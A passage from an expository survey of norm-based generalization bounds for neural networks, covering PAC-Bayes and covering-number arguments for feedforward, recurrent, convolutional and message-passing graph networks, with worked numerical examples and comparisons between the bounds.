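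Since $(1+1/L)^L$ never exceeds $e$, following this through all $L$ layers gives

$$\Delta_L \;\le\; e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|A_\ell\|_2\Big)\sum_{\ell=1}^L\frac{\|E_\ell\|_2}{\|A_\ell\|_2}.$$

The noise has the same standard deviation $s$ in every layer, which is a problem when one matrix is much smaller than the others. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the matrices. ReLU is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If two layers have spectral norms 8 and 2, halving the first matrix and doubling the second gives both a norm of 4 and leaves the network's output unchanged. In the same way, any ReLU network has an equivalent in which every layer has the same spectral norm $\beta$, the geometric mean of the original norms.

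With equal norms, a standard result on random matrices shows that the noise stays within the limit for

$$s = \frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,B\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{r\ln(4Lr)}}.$$

This value of $s$ then goes into the divergence term, $\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$.

There is one remaining difficulty. The value of $s$ depends on $\beta$, and so on the trained weights, but the prior must not depend on them. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the bound separately for each value on a grid fixed in advance, and then take a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. The grid can be small. If $\beta$ is very low, no output reaches the margin threshold, and if it is very high, the bound exceeds 1, so the theorem holds trivially in both cases. The values in between need about $L\,m^{1/(2L)}$ grid points, which is 20 for ten layers and a million examples. The result is

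$$\text{expected error} \le \text{margin error} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2\,r\ln(Lr)\,\prod_\ell\|A_\ell\|_2^2\,\sum_\ell \frac{\|A_\ell\|_F^2}{\|A_\ell\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{Lm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 m}}\right).$$

For the ten rotations of width 64, each ratio in the sum is 64, and the expression again drops below 1 at about 4.1 million examples if we leave out constants and logarithms. Restoring the constants from the proof raises that number to about 450 billion. The two bounds agree when all the units in a layer have weights of the same total size. Otherwise, the published version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is smaller, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge.

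Counting weights gives a better bound in this example. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is of order $L^2r^2$ up to logarithms, which is about 410,000 here. Neyshabur and colleagues find that their bound can improve on this only if $\|A_\ell\|_F^2/\|A_\ell\|_2^2$ is well below $r/L$, which is 6.4 here. The matrices must therefore stretch vectors strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Weight matrices that look random don't do this, so the norm-based bound has no advantage for them.

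The rescaling step requires a homogeneous nonlinearity and a separate matrix in each layer. A ReLU GCN has both, but the message-passing network of Garg and colleagues applies the same matrix $W_2$ at every step, adds the node's own features again each time, and may use a nonlinearity that is not homogeneous, such as tanh. The perturbation step also tracks a single vector through the layers, whereas a graph has one vector per node. Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020) had to change both steps in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*.

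### One matrix along a chain

Recurrent networks already lack separate matrices, so they show what happens to these arguments when a network reuses its weights. Chen and colleagues begin with the size of the hidden state. Suppose that the inputs have norm at most 1 and the nonlinearity has Lipschitz constant 1. Each step multiplies the previous state by $U$ and adds a new input multiplied by $W$, so

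$$\|h_\ell\| \le \|U\|_2\,\|h_{\ell-1}\| + \|W\|_2, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|h_L\| \le \|W\|_2\big(1+\|U\|_2+\dots+\|U\|_2^{L-1}\big).$$

The bracket is a geometric series, equal to $(\|U\|_2^L-1)/(\|U\|_2-1)$, or to $L$ when $\|U\|_2 = 1$. When the length $L$ increases from 5 to 10, the bracket grows from 1.94 to 2.00 for a norm of 0.5, from 5 to 10 for a norm of 1, and from 31 to 1,023 for a norm of 2. For a norm of 0.5, it never exceeds 2 at any length.

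Next, Chen and colleagues compare two networks with different weights. Replacing $U$ with $U'$ alters every step by the same difference $U-U'$, and later steps enlarge or shrink the changes from earlier ones. Adding everything up, they find that the final state moves by at most $L\,\|W\|_2\,\|U-U'\|_2$ times the geometric series. The sharing of weights makes this sum necessary, but it also keeps the cover small. The network has three matrices at any length, so three covers are enough, and the logarithm of the size of the combined cover is at most of order

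$$r^2\log\left(\frac{\sqrt r\,L}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\|U\|_2^L-1}{\|U\|_2-1}\right),$$

where $r$ is the largest width and $\varepsilon$ the accuracy. Sensitivity to the weights, which can be exponential in $L$, now appears only inside a logarithm.

Outside the logarithm, the final bound contains the size of the hidden state. Tanh keeps each of the $r$ entries between $-1$ and 1, so the state's norm is at most $\sqrt r$ however large the series becomes. The complexity term is then of order

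$$\frac{r\,\|V\|_2}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;\min\left\{\sqrt r,\;\|W\|_2\,\frac{\|U\|_2^L-1}{\|U\|_2-1}\right\}\sqrt{\log\left(L\sqrt{rm}\,\frac{\|U\|_2^L-1}{\|U\|_2-1}\right)}.$$

This gives three regimes. The table compares them with an earlier bound by Zhang, Lei and Dhillon (2018), who adapted the PAC-Bayes approach to recurrent networks. The table leaves out logarithms and treats the norms of $V$ and $W$ as constants.

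| Spectral norm of $U$ | Chen and colleagues | Zhang, Lei and Dhillon |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | $r/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $rL^2/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |
| Exactly 1 | $rL/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $rL^2/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |
| Above 1 | $\sqrt{r^3L}/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $rL^2\|U\|_2^L/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |

When the spectral norm of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1, the sequence length $L$ has little effect on the bound, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a network also loses information about early inputs, which limits what it can represent. When the norm is above 1, the bound grows only with $\sqrt L$, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of a term that is exponential in $L$. This result requires a bounded nonlinearity. ReLU does not limit the size of the hidden state, so with ReLU the bound grows exponentially with $L$.

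The spectral norm of $U$ can exceed 1 in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 128 hidden units on Wikipedia text, using sequences of length 56, and measured a norm of 2.68. The geometric series is then about $5.6\times10^{23}$, while the cap from tanh is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. They also adapted the matrix covers of Bartlett and colleagues and the noise argument of Neyshabur and colleagues, both developed for feedforward networks. For this network, both resulting bounds grow exponentially with sequence length, as does the 2018 bound. The bound that uses the tanh cap is far smaller, but if $\|V\|_2 = \gamma$ and the constants are left out, it drops below 1 only with more than 100 million training sequences.

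Chen and colleagues obtain a similar formula for long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps. In this formula, the gates' values multiply the recurrent norm, so partly closed gates can bring the ratio of the series below 1.

On a chain, each state has one predecessor, and the ratio of the series is $\|U\|_2$. A node with $d$ neighbours has $d$ predecessors, so the ratio can be up to $d$ times larger. With two neighbours, a norm of 0.5 can therefore give a ratio of 1, at which the series diverges. Reusing the matrix at each step does not increase the ratio.

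### Shared weights on a regular grid

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, share weights across the width of a layer, as graph networks do, by applying the same weights to a small window at every position in the image. With 3-by-3-pixel windows and 64 numbers per pixel in both the input and output, a layer has 36,864 weights, while a fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would have about 4.3 billion for a 32-by-32 image.

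A convolution is a linear map, so the feedforward bounds apply to it once it is written out as one large matrix. They gain nothing from the repetition in that matrix, however, and Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, set out to use it. They assume that every layer starts training with spectral norm 1, and let $D$ be the total distance, in spectral norm, that training moves the layers. For a network with $p$ weights and $D \ge 5$, their bound on the generalization gap is

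$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(D+\log(1/\gamma)\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number of pixels does not appear.

They derive it by replacing the layers of one network with those of another, one at a time. If layer $i$ has moved by $D_i$, its norm is at most $1 + D_i$, and the product of these norms is at most $e^{D}$. Swapping one layer therefore changes the output by at most $e^{D}$ times the difference between the old layer and the new one. The logarithm of the size of a cover of the $p$ weights is then of order $p\,D$, because the exponential appears inside the logarithm, as it did for recurrent networks. Each weight counts once because the cover is over the $p$ shared weights rather than the entries of the written-out matrix.

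Long and Sedghi compare their bound with Bartlett and colleagues' bound in a simple case, where each layer starts as the identity and training adds the same small amount to every weight. Doubling the height and width of the image makes the older bound four times larger and leaves theirs unchanged. In this case, the older bound also grows exponentially with depth, while theirs grows linearly. The example assumes that the network stays close to its starting point, which is the situation their theorem addresses.

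They also trained ten-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10. The generalization gap grew with the product $p\,D$ but barely changed with $p$ alone. They attribute this to the weights of wider networks moving less during training, so that $D$ falls as $p$ rises.

Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to a convolutional recurrent network, which reuses its weights across both positions and steps. With $k$ filters of length $k$, normalised so that no step stretches the state, their bound is of order $kL/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ and depends only logarithmically on the width of the state. The message-passing network of Garg and colleagues shares its weights in the same two ways, so weight sharing alone cannot explain why the older proofs do not carry over.

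The spectral norm of a convolutional layer is nearly independent of the image because every window on the grid has the same number of positions, and each position has its own weights. In Long and Sedghi's example, adding $\epsilon$ to every weight raises the norm by $\epsilon$ times the number of weights that feed one output, regardless of image size. On a graph, the neighbourhood corresponds to the window, but its size varies between nodes and between examples, and the neighbours all share one weight matrix because they have no order.

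### Vacuous values and later improvements

The bounds for feedforward networks were vacuous for networks of practical size. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) found that the leading Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks were all vacuous when evaluated on real networks after ordinary training. They then searched numerically for the noise distribution that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound, rather than deriving a formula in terms of norms. This gave non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights, but for versions of those networks with random noise in the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues concede that these numerical bounds are much tighter than their own or those of Bartlett and colleagues.

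Long and Sedghi's bound also depends on an unknown universal constant, so *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists it among the bounds that nobody can evaluate. The same work describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, citing a large experimental comparison by Jiang and colleagues. This is compatible with the AlexNet experiments, which kept the architecture fixed and varied the data and labels. A measure can separate real labels from random ones and still rank different networks trained on the same data badly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that the norms are known only after training, so the bounds cannot predict in advance how well a network will generalize.

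Later work has tightened the bounds, mostly by modest amounts. For recurrent networks, *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and Ma, 2024) removed the need for a bounded nonlinearity and calculated more exactly how a change in $U$ builds up along the chain. Chen and colleagues had used $L$ times the geometric series, which gives about 20 for a norm of 0.5 and length 10, while the exact sum is about 4. On three public datasets, the new bound was on average 13.80% below the next best bound with tanh and 3.01% below it with ReLU. Improvements of this size make little difference when a bound is several orders of magnitude too large.

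In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) revised the noise argument for feedforward networks. Neyshabur and colleagues add equally strong noise to every weight, although a trained network may tolerate a large change in one weight and hardly any in another. Yi and colleagues vary the noise using a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each weight, and choose the noise that minimises the divergence term. They report bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) seeks non-vacuous values for shallow networks by explicitly including the initial weights in a Rademacher bound.

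## The 2020 bound that splits a graph into trees

In 2020, Garg and colleagues adapted the norm-based argument for recurrent networks to message-passing networks. As Chen and colleagues did for a chain, they work out how far the output can move when the weights move, cover the weights with a grid, and convert the size of the grid into a bound on Rademacher complexity. The recurrent argument follows a single hidden state, but the label of a graph depends on the vectors of all its nodes. So Garg and colleagues first split the graph into the computation trees of its nodes, then follow the root of one tree.

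### The network and the conditions on it

The network is the message-passing one with shared weights described earlier. At each step, for each node $v$, it applies $g$ to the neighbours' vectors, sums the results and applies $\rho$ to the sum. It then multiplies by $W_2$, adds $W_1x_v$ and applies $\phi$. After $L$ steps, a classifier with weight vector $\beta$ gives node $v$ the probability $\psi(\beta^\top h_v^L)$, where $\psi$ is the logistic sigmoid. The output $f(G)$ is the average of these probabilities over the nodes. The margin is computed from the probabilities of the two labels, so it always lies between $-1$ and 1.

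The theorem needs limits on the inputs, the weights and the fixed functions:

- Every node's feature vector has norm at most $B_x$, and no node has more than $d$ neighbours.
- $W_1$ and $W_2$ have spectral norms at most $B_1$ and $B_2$, and $\beta$ has norm at most $B_\beta$.
- The functions $\phi$, $\rho$ and $g$ map zero to zero and have Lipschitz constants $C_\phi$, $C_\rho$ and $C_g$.
- Every entry of $\phi$'s output lies between $-b$ and $b$.

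Tanh meets the last condition with $b = 1$, while ReLU violates it. The number of nodes is free.

### From graphs to single trees

A node's final vector depends only on its computation tree. The output for a graph is therefore an average over trees, which is the same as the expected output for the tree $T$ of a randomly chosen node:

$$f(G) = \mathbb E_{T \sim G}\big[f_c(T)\big],$$

where $f_c(T)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the root of $T$. In the star with three leaves, if the leaves have identical features, the hub's tree has weight $1/4$ and the leaf's tree has weight $3/4$. If the classifier gives 0.9 for the hub's tree and 0.3 for the leaf's, the output is 0.45 and the network predicts label 0.

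Now draw one node at random from each of the $m$ training graphs, and let $t_1,\dots,t_m$ be their trees. With random signs $\epsilon_j$ and the supremum running over all allowed weights,

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon \sup \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \epsilon_j\, \mathbb E_{t_j}\big[f_c(t_j)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{t_1,\dots,t_m}\, \mathbb E_\epsilon \sup \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \epsilon_j f_c(t_j).$$

The left side is the Rademacher complexity on the graphs, and the right side is the average complexity on samples of $m$ single trees. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima. The weights on the right may depend on which trees were sampled, while the left side uses one set of weights for all the trees of a graph. The inequality is Proposition 6 of the paper, and it means that a complexity bound for single trees also applies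 to graphs.

The margin is a linear function of the output, so the same step works for margins. The margin loss levels off at 0 and 1, so it isn't linear. Talagrand's contraction lemma, a standard result, removes the loss before this step and introduces a factor of $1/\gamma$.

A small example shows how loose this step can be. Suppose the only training graph is a red node joined to a blue one, and the class has two models. One gives red nodes probability 1 and blue nodes probability 0, and the other does the reverse. Both models output one half for the graph, so the class cannot fit a random sign and its complexity is 0. For either node alone, one model outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so the complexity is one half.

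### How a change in the weights travels up a tree

Take a second network with weights $W_1'$ and $W_2'$, and let $\Delta_L$ be the distance between the two networks' vectors at the root of the same tree. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the norm of the aggregated input $\rho(\sum g)$. The difference at the root comes from the change in $W_1$ acting on the root's features, the change in $W_2$ acting on the aggregated input, and the changes that the children pass up:

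$$\Delta_L \;\le\; C_\phi B_x \|W_1 - W_1'\|_2 + C_\phi R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|_2 + C\,d\,\max_j \Delta_{L-1,j}, \qquad C = C_\rho C_g C_\phi B_2 .$$

The maximum runs over the root's children $j$. Garg and colleagues call the product $C$ the percolation complexity. It is the largest factor by which one child's change can grow as it passes to the parent.

The factor $d$ comes from the sum over neighbours, and the inequality also holds at a vertex with fewer than $d$ children. Neither depends on the order of the children. If they did, as Garg and colleagues point out, the complexity would depend on the worst ordering. Even a two-step tree with four children per vertex has five vertices that aggregate, each with 24 possible orderings, for a total of nearly 8 million combinations.

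Weight sharing matters when the recursion continues down the tree. In a feedforward network each layer has its own change in weights. Here every level adds the same two changes again, and the total is

$$\Delta_L \le M\Big(B_x\|W_1-W_1'\|_2 + R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|_2\Big), \qquad M = C_\phi\,\frac{(Cd)^L-1}{Cd-1},$$

where the fraction is the sum of the geometric series $1 + Cd + (Cd)^2 + \dots + (Cd)^{L-1}$.

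Suppose all the Lipschitz constants are 1, the neighbour weights have norm 0.5 and every vertex has four children. The root contributes 1. Its four children contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2, and the 16 vertices below them contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 4. The number of vertices quadruples at each level while the effect of each vertex halves, so the overall total is 31 for five steps and 1,023 for ten. On a chain with the same weights, the total stays below 2 at any length.

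The series levels off as $L$ grows only when $Cd$ is below 1. The critical value of $C$ is therefore $1/d$, whereas a recurrent network becomes critical when its recurrent matrix has norm 1. With unit Lipschitz constants, the critical norm of the neighbour matrix is 0.25 for a degree of 4 and 0.001 for a degree of 1,000. If the network averages the neighbours instead of summing them, the aggregate changes by no more than the neighbour that changes most, so the factor $d$ disappears from the recursion and the critical value returns to 1.

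The size of the vectors follows the same series, up to the ceiling of $b\sqrt r$ that the bounded activation sets, so

$$R \le C_\rho C_g\, d\, \min\big\{b\sqrt r,\; B_1B_xM\big\}.$$

### Covering the weights

The classifier's vector $\beta$ can also change. Let $Z = C_\phi B_1B_x + C_\phi B_2R$, which is an upper limit on the norm of the root's vector. The predicted probability then moves by at most $Z\|\beta-\beta'\|_2 + B_\beta\Delta_L$. To keep this below $\varepsilon$, Garg and colleagues cover $\beta$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ separately and allow each cover a third of the error. If the features also have width $r$, these three objects hold $2r^2 + r$ numbers in all. Let $J$ be the largest of the three quantities $Z$, $M\sqrt r\,B_1B_x$ and $M\sqrt r\,B_2R$. The logarithm of the size of the combined cover then never exceeds

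$$3r^2\log\left(1+\frac{6\,J\,B_\beta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

A network of width 64 has 8,256 parameters, whether it runs for two steps on a molecule or for ten steps on a graph with a million nodes. *Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms* (2026) says that the number of nodes drops out of graph-network bounds of this type because the size of the cover depends on the parameters, which do not depend on the graph.

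Dudley's integral and the contraction lemma turn the cover into Proposition 7, the main result. The Rademacher complexity of the margin loss on $m$ trees is at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma m} + \frac{24\,r\,B_\beta Z}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sqrt{3\log Q}, \qquad Q = 24\,J\,B_\beta\sqrt m.$$

The generalization bound contains twice this amount plus the usual confidence term. Garg and colleagues add that $B_1$ and $B_2$ can be the norms of the learned matrices. Strictly, this requires a union bound over a grid of possible norms, as in the PAC-Bayes proof for feedforward networks, but that adds little to the result.

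### Three regimes, as for recurrent networks

As in the recurrent bound, the series $M$ raises the bound much less inside the logarithm than outside it. When $Cd$ exceeds 1, $M$ grows exponentially with $L$, but inside $Q$ it contributes only $\sqrt L$ growth to the bound, because the bound depends on the square root of $\log Q$. In the example with four children, going from five steps to ten multiplies the series by 33 but only doubles its logarithm, from 3.4 to 6.9. Outside the logarithm, in $Z$, the cap from the bounded activation replaces the exponential with a factor of $\sqrt r$.

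Garg and colleagues set their result beside the recurrent bound of Chen and colleagues, leaving out logarithms and treating the remaining norms as constants.

| Percolation complexity $C$ | Message-passing network | Recurrent network in the matching regime |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/d$ | $rd/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $r/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |
| Exactly $1/d$ | $rdL/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $rL/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |
| Above $1/d$ | $rd\sqrt{rL}/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ | $r\sqrt{rL}/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ |

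In the recurrent column, the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix replaces $C$, and the boundary between the regimes is at 1. When $d = 1$, the tree becomes a chain and the two columns are identical.

For a network with $r = 64$, $d = 4$, $L = 4$ and a margin threshold of 1, the middle row gives $1{,}024/\sqrt m$, which drops below 1 with more than about a million training graphs. The counting bound for sigmoid networks needs about $6\times10^{13}$ graphs at the same width with 30 nodes per graph. Even if the number of steps grows to equal the width, the last row gives $r^2d$, which for these sizes is 480 times smaller than the $r^3n$ in the counting bound.

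A million graphs is already a lot, and the proposition's actual constants raise the requirement to about 14 billion if every norm limit and Lipschitz constant is 1 except $B_2 = 1/4$. For a dataset the size of NCI1, which has 4,110 molecules, the simplified expression is 16, so it is vacuous even without the constants. Garg and colleagues write that because the graph and recurrent bounds are comparable, the practical success of graph networks is not surprising. That seems too generous, since the recurrent bound is also vacuous at realistic sizes. The comparison does show that moving from chains to trees adds little to the bound.

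Branching adds even less to the bound than the table suggests. In $Z$, the degree appears only in the product $C_\phi B_2\cdot C_\rho C_g d$, which is $Cd$. In the first two rows, this product is at most 1 however large the degree is. Substituting $C = 1/d$ into the proposition gives $rL/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, which is exactly the recurrent entry, and reduces the million graphs to about 65,500. In these two rows, branching lowers the critical value, so the neighbour weights must shrink as the degree rises.

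The bound has become the standard one for whole-graph tasks, though it is sometimes quoted without its conditions. Ayday and colleagues give the middle row, width times depth times degree over $\sqrt m$, without the restriction on $C$. They infer that $m$ must be much larger than the width times the depth, but because of the square root, $m$ has to exceed the square of the numerator.

### Where the argument is loose

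The recursion assumes that every vertex of the tree has $d$ children, which can be far from true of real graphs. For a star with 100 leaves, neighbour weights of norm 0.1, unit Lipschitz constants and four steps, $Cd = 10$ and the series is $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$. In the hub's actual tree, vertices with 100 children alternate with vertices that have one. The four levels where the weights act hold 1, 100, 100 and 10,000 vertices, so the sum is $1 + 10 + 1 + 10 = 22$. For a leaf's tree it is only 2.2. The bound is so much larger because one well-connected node makes it assume 100 children at every vertex of every tree, and none of the actual trees branches that much.

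Reducing graphs to trees also loses any benefit from averaging over nodes. In their appendix, Garg and colleagues describe the worst case for their bound as one in which each graph is a single computation tree. NCI1 contains over 120,000 trees, about 30 per molecule, but the sample size $m$ in the bound is only 4,110, the number of molecules. Replacing $m$ with 120,000 would be wrong because atoms in the same molecule depend on one another. Still, an average over 30 nodes is usually harder to fit to noise than the output at one node, and the proof does not account for this.

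The theorem covers only one update rule, for two classes of graph. Garg and colleagues expect the proof to extend easily to messages weighted by edge features, and they think other updates, such as one modelled on loopy belief propagation, could be analysed similarly. A GCN differs more because it has a separate matrix for each layer. The cover would then involve about $Lr^2$ numbers, which would add a factor of roughly $\sqrt L$, and the powers of $Cd$ would become products of different norms. Later in 2020, Liao and colleagues analysed GCNs with a PAC-Bayes argument and also reported a better dependence on degree and width for message-passing networks.

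Ayday and colleagues object that all bounds of this kind ignore training and so cannot explain how trained graph networks behave. Many of these networks lose accuracy sharply as layers are added, because repeated averaging makes all the node vectors alike, which is called oversmoothing. A bound that rises with $L$ does not explain this loss, because it limits only the gap between training and test error. A network whose node vectors are all alike has high training and test error, so the gap may be small.

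### Networks that number their neighbours

Garg and colleagues also considered networks that can tell a node's neighbours apart. *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2019) introduced networks with port numbers. Each node numbers the ends of its edges, called ports, from 1 to its degree. The numbering is consistent if, whenever port $i$ of node $u$ leads to port $j$ of node $v$, port $j$ of $v$ leads back to port $i$ of $u$. Numbering the edges one by one produces a consistent numbering in linear time.

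A node can then send different messages through different ports, which makes the network more expressive. With a suitable numbering, the network can distinguish a pair of triangles from a ring of six nodes, which ordinary message passing cannot do if all the nodes have the same features. Garg and colleagues show that it fails to distinguish them with another numbering of the same graphs.

Half of the generalization proof carries over, since the computation still unrolls into trees, now with port numbers on the edges. But the aggregation can now depend on the port at which each message arrives, so a plain sum is not general enough. Garg and colleagues prove that a weighted sum is sufficient. If messages come from a countable set and neighbourhoods have bounded size, any function of the numbered messages can be computed from $\sum_i g(p_i)f(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the message that arrives at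 port $p_i$.

The construction stores messages in decimal digits. Suppose there are three kinds of message, with kinds 1, 2 and 3 encoded as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the digits shift three places to the right for each further port. Kind 2 at port 1 and kind 1 at port 2 then add up to 0.010100, while swapping the two messages gives 0.100010, so the sum shows which message came through which port.

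They expect a worse generalization bound for these networks, because the port number appears as an exponent and the aggregation's complexity grows rapidly with neighbourhood size. In the example, a function that reads the fourth port has to magnify that port's digits by a factor of a billion relative to the first port's. This would make any bound built on Lipschitz constants much larger. They left the detailed analysis to future work.

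The bound may be pessimistic more because of the construction than because of port numbers themselves. Suppose that a network had one matrix of norm at most $B_2$ for each port. The recursion would keep the same factor $Cd$, since the children's changes would still add up, and the cover would be over $(d+1)r^2$ matrix entries instead of $2r^2$. For a degree of 4, the bound would grow by a factor of only about 1.6. Such a network would make use of the order of the messages, though it could not compute every function of the numbered messages in one step.

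### Later Rademacher bounds for whole graphs

*On the Generalization of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Karczewski, Souza and Garg, 2024) extended the method to graphs whose nodes have positions in space, such as molecules. Each node has coordinates as well as a feature vector. Messages depend on the distances between nodes, so rotating, shifting or reflecting a molecule does not change predictions such as its energy. Small feedforward networks compute the messages and updates, with separate weights in each layer.

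The proof follows the same steps. For $K$ weight matrices of width at most $r$, the main term is of order

$$\frac{r\sqrt K}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\log\big(\Gamma\max\{1,\|W_i\|_2\}\big)},$$

where $\Gamma$ collects the degree, the depth, the width and similar quantities. The coefficient $w_i$ is largest for the earliest layers. The norms appear as a sum of logarithms, whereas the feedforward bounds of 2017 contain their product. A single large norm therefore matters less, and reducing a norm below 1 brings no benefit.

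To compare their bound with the 2020 bound by Garg and colleagues, Karczewski and colleagues simplified their setting to shared weights and one hidden layer per small network. Their bound then grows with degree $d$ as $\sqrt{\log d}$, compared with $d\sqrt{\log d}$ for the 2020 bound. It grows faster with depth $L$, at about $L^{1.5}$ compared with at most $L$, ignoring logarithms.

The better dependence on degree probably comes mostly from the capped loss rather than from equivariance. Karczewski and colleagues measure error by a squared difference capped at 1, so Dudley's integral can run over a fixed range and everything that measures the size of the vectors stays under the logarithm. The same approach works in the 2020 setting, because its margins lie between $-1$ and 1 and the factor $B_\beta Z$ in the last step can be replaced by 1. The resulting bound is of order $r/(\gamma\sqrt m)$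 up to the critical value and $r\sqrt L/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ above it. The degree appears only in logarithms, and the activation need not be bounded. In the worked case, the number of graphs needed falls from 14 billion to about 500 million, but the bound remains useless for a benchmark of a few thousand molecules.

The bound for the equivariant architecture depends on how a node moves its coordinates towards or away from a neighbour. The node can divide the displacement by the distance plus a constant $\varepsilon$. This normalisation makes the bound polynomial in the number of layers, whereas the same proof gives an exponential bound without it. In experiments on QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed chemical properties, the normalised networks also had smaller generalization gaps, especially at greater depth.

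Karczewski and colleagues trained on 2,000 molecules for each of four properties and compared the measured generalization gap with the bound. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.90 during training, 0.93 to 0.98 across five widths, and 0.89 to 0.96 across four depths. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because two curves that both rise over four or five points correlate strongly.

A better test of the bound is whether it suggests a useful change to training. In five-layer networks predicting the energy gap between two molecular orbitals, adding the weighted sum of logarithms to the training objective as a penalty reduced test error from 0.254 to 0.174 and the generalization gap from 0.229 to 0.102. Penalizing the plain average of the norms left both almost unchanged. The advantage was small or absent in some of the three-layer networks.

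*Convexified Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2025) replaces graph neural networks with a convex relaxation, for which training can reach the global minimum. It bounds the Rademacher complexity of the relaxed class of models for two-class problems with node features of norm at most 1. The guarantee then applies to the model with the lowest training error, which ordinary training may never find.

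Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, dispense with weights and norms altogether. The 1-WL test gives each graph a colour, namely the collection of its nodes' final colours, and a message-passing network must give the same output to all graphs of one colour. Suppose that the sample of $m$ graphs contains $k$ colours, with $\mu_j$ graphs of colour $j$. The random signs within a colour largely cancel, leaving a sum whose size is at most about $\sqrt{\mu_j}$ on average. For outputs between $-1$ and 1,

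$$\hat{\mathfrak R} \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^k\sqrt{\mu_j} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac km}.$$

With 10,000 graphs in 100 colours, the complexity is at most 0.1 for any width, depth or weights. If all the graphs have different colours, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore strongest when many training graphs have the same structure, and useless for a varied collection of molecules, where only a limit on the weights can help.

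The same argument works for any architecture and any colouring that limits what the architecture can distinguish. A more expressive network splits the sample into more colours and gets a larger bound. A larger upper bound does not confirm that the network generalizes worse, because a network that can separate two graphs may still learn to treat them alike. Carrasco and colleagues nevertheless take the larger bound as confirmation that expressive power worsens generalization, which Garg and colleagues also expected of port numbers. Carrasco and colleagues leave to future work the experiments that would show how often networks learn to treat separable graphs alike.

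## Adapting the feedforward proof to graphs, 2020 to 2026

Garg and colleagues built on the covering argument for recurrent networks. Later in 2020, Liao and colleagues built instead on Neyshabur and colleagues' noise argument for feedforward networks. The step that estimates how the effect of a change in the weights grows from layer to layer fails on graphs, as does the step that rescales the layers to have the same norm.

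Liao and colleagues count the final readout as a layer, so a network with $L$ layers updates its node vectors $L-1$ times. Their $d$ is the maximum degree plus one, because a GCN includes each node among its own neighbours. In the formulas below, $d$ is the maximum degree itself, and $d+1$ appears where their proof requires it.

### A norm that ReLU can raise

The feedforward proof follows one vector through the layers, but a GCN has a matrix $H$ with one row per node. The obvious adaptation is to follow the spectral norm of $H$. Applying the diffusion matrix $S$ and a weight matrix $W$ multiplies this norm by at most $\|S\|_2\|W\|_2$, as the proof requires.

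The nonlinearity causes the problem because ReLU can raise the spectral norm of a matrix, even though it never lengthens a single vector. Suppose two nodes have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which form the rows of a matrix. The rows are perpendicular and both have length $\sqrt2$, so the spectral norm is also $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. After ReLU the rows are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, which point in more similar directions, and the spectral norm rises to about 1.62. The simplest general guarantee is that ReLU raises the norm by at most a factor of $\sqrt r$. For a width of 64, that would add a factor of 8 at every layer.

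Liao and colleagues instead track the largest norm of any row, where each row is one node's vector. In the example it stays at 1.41, and ReLU can never raise it because ReLU cannot lengthen a vector. However, multiplying by $S$ now contributes a larger factor to the bound. For a node of degree $d_i$, the multiplication produces a weighted sum of $d_i+1$ vectors, including the node's own. Each weight is at most $1/\sqrt{d_i+1}$, so the weights add up to at most $\sqrt{d_i+1}$.

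Let $\Phi_\ell$ be the longest row after layer $\ell$, and let $\Psi_\ell$ be the largest change at any node when noise $E_\ell$ enters each weight matrix. Then

$$\Phi_\ell \le \sqrt{d+1}\,\|W_\ell\|_2\,\Phi_{\ell-1}, \qquad \Psi_\ell \le \sqrt{d+1}\,\Big(\|W_\ell+E_\ell\|_2\,\Psi_{\ell-1} + \|E_\ell\|_2\,\Phi_{\ell-1}\Big).$$

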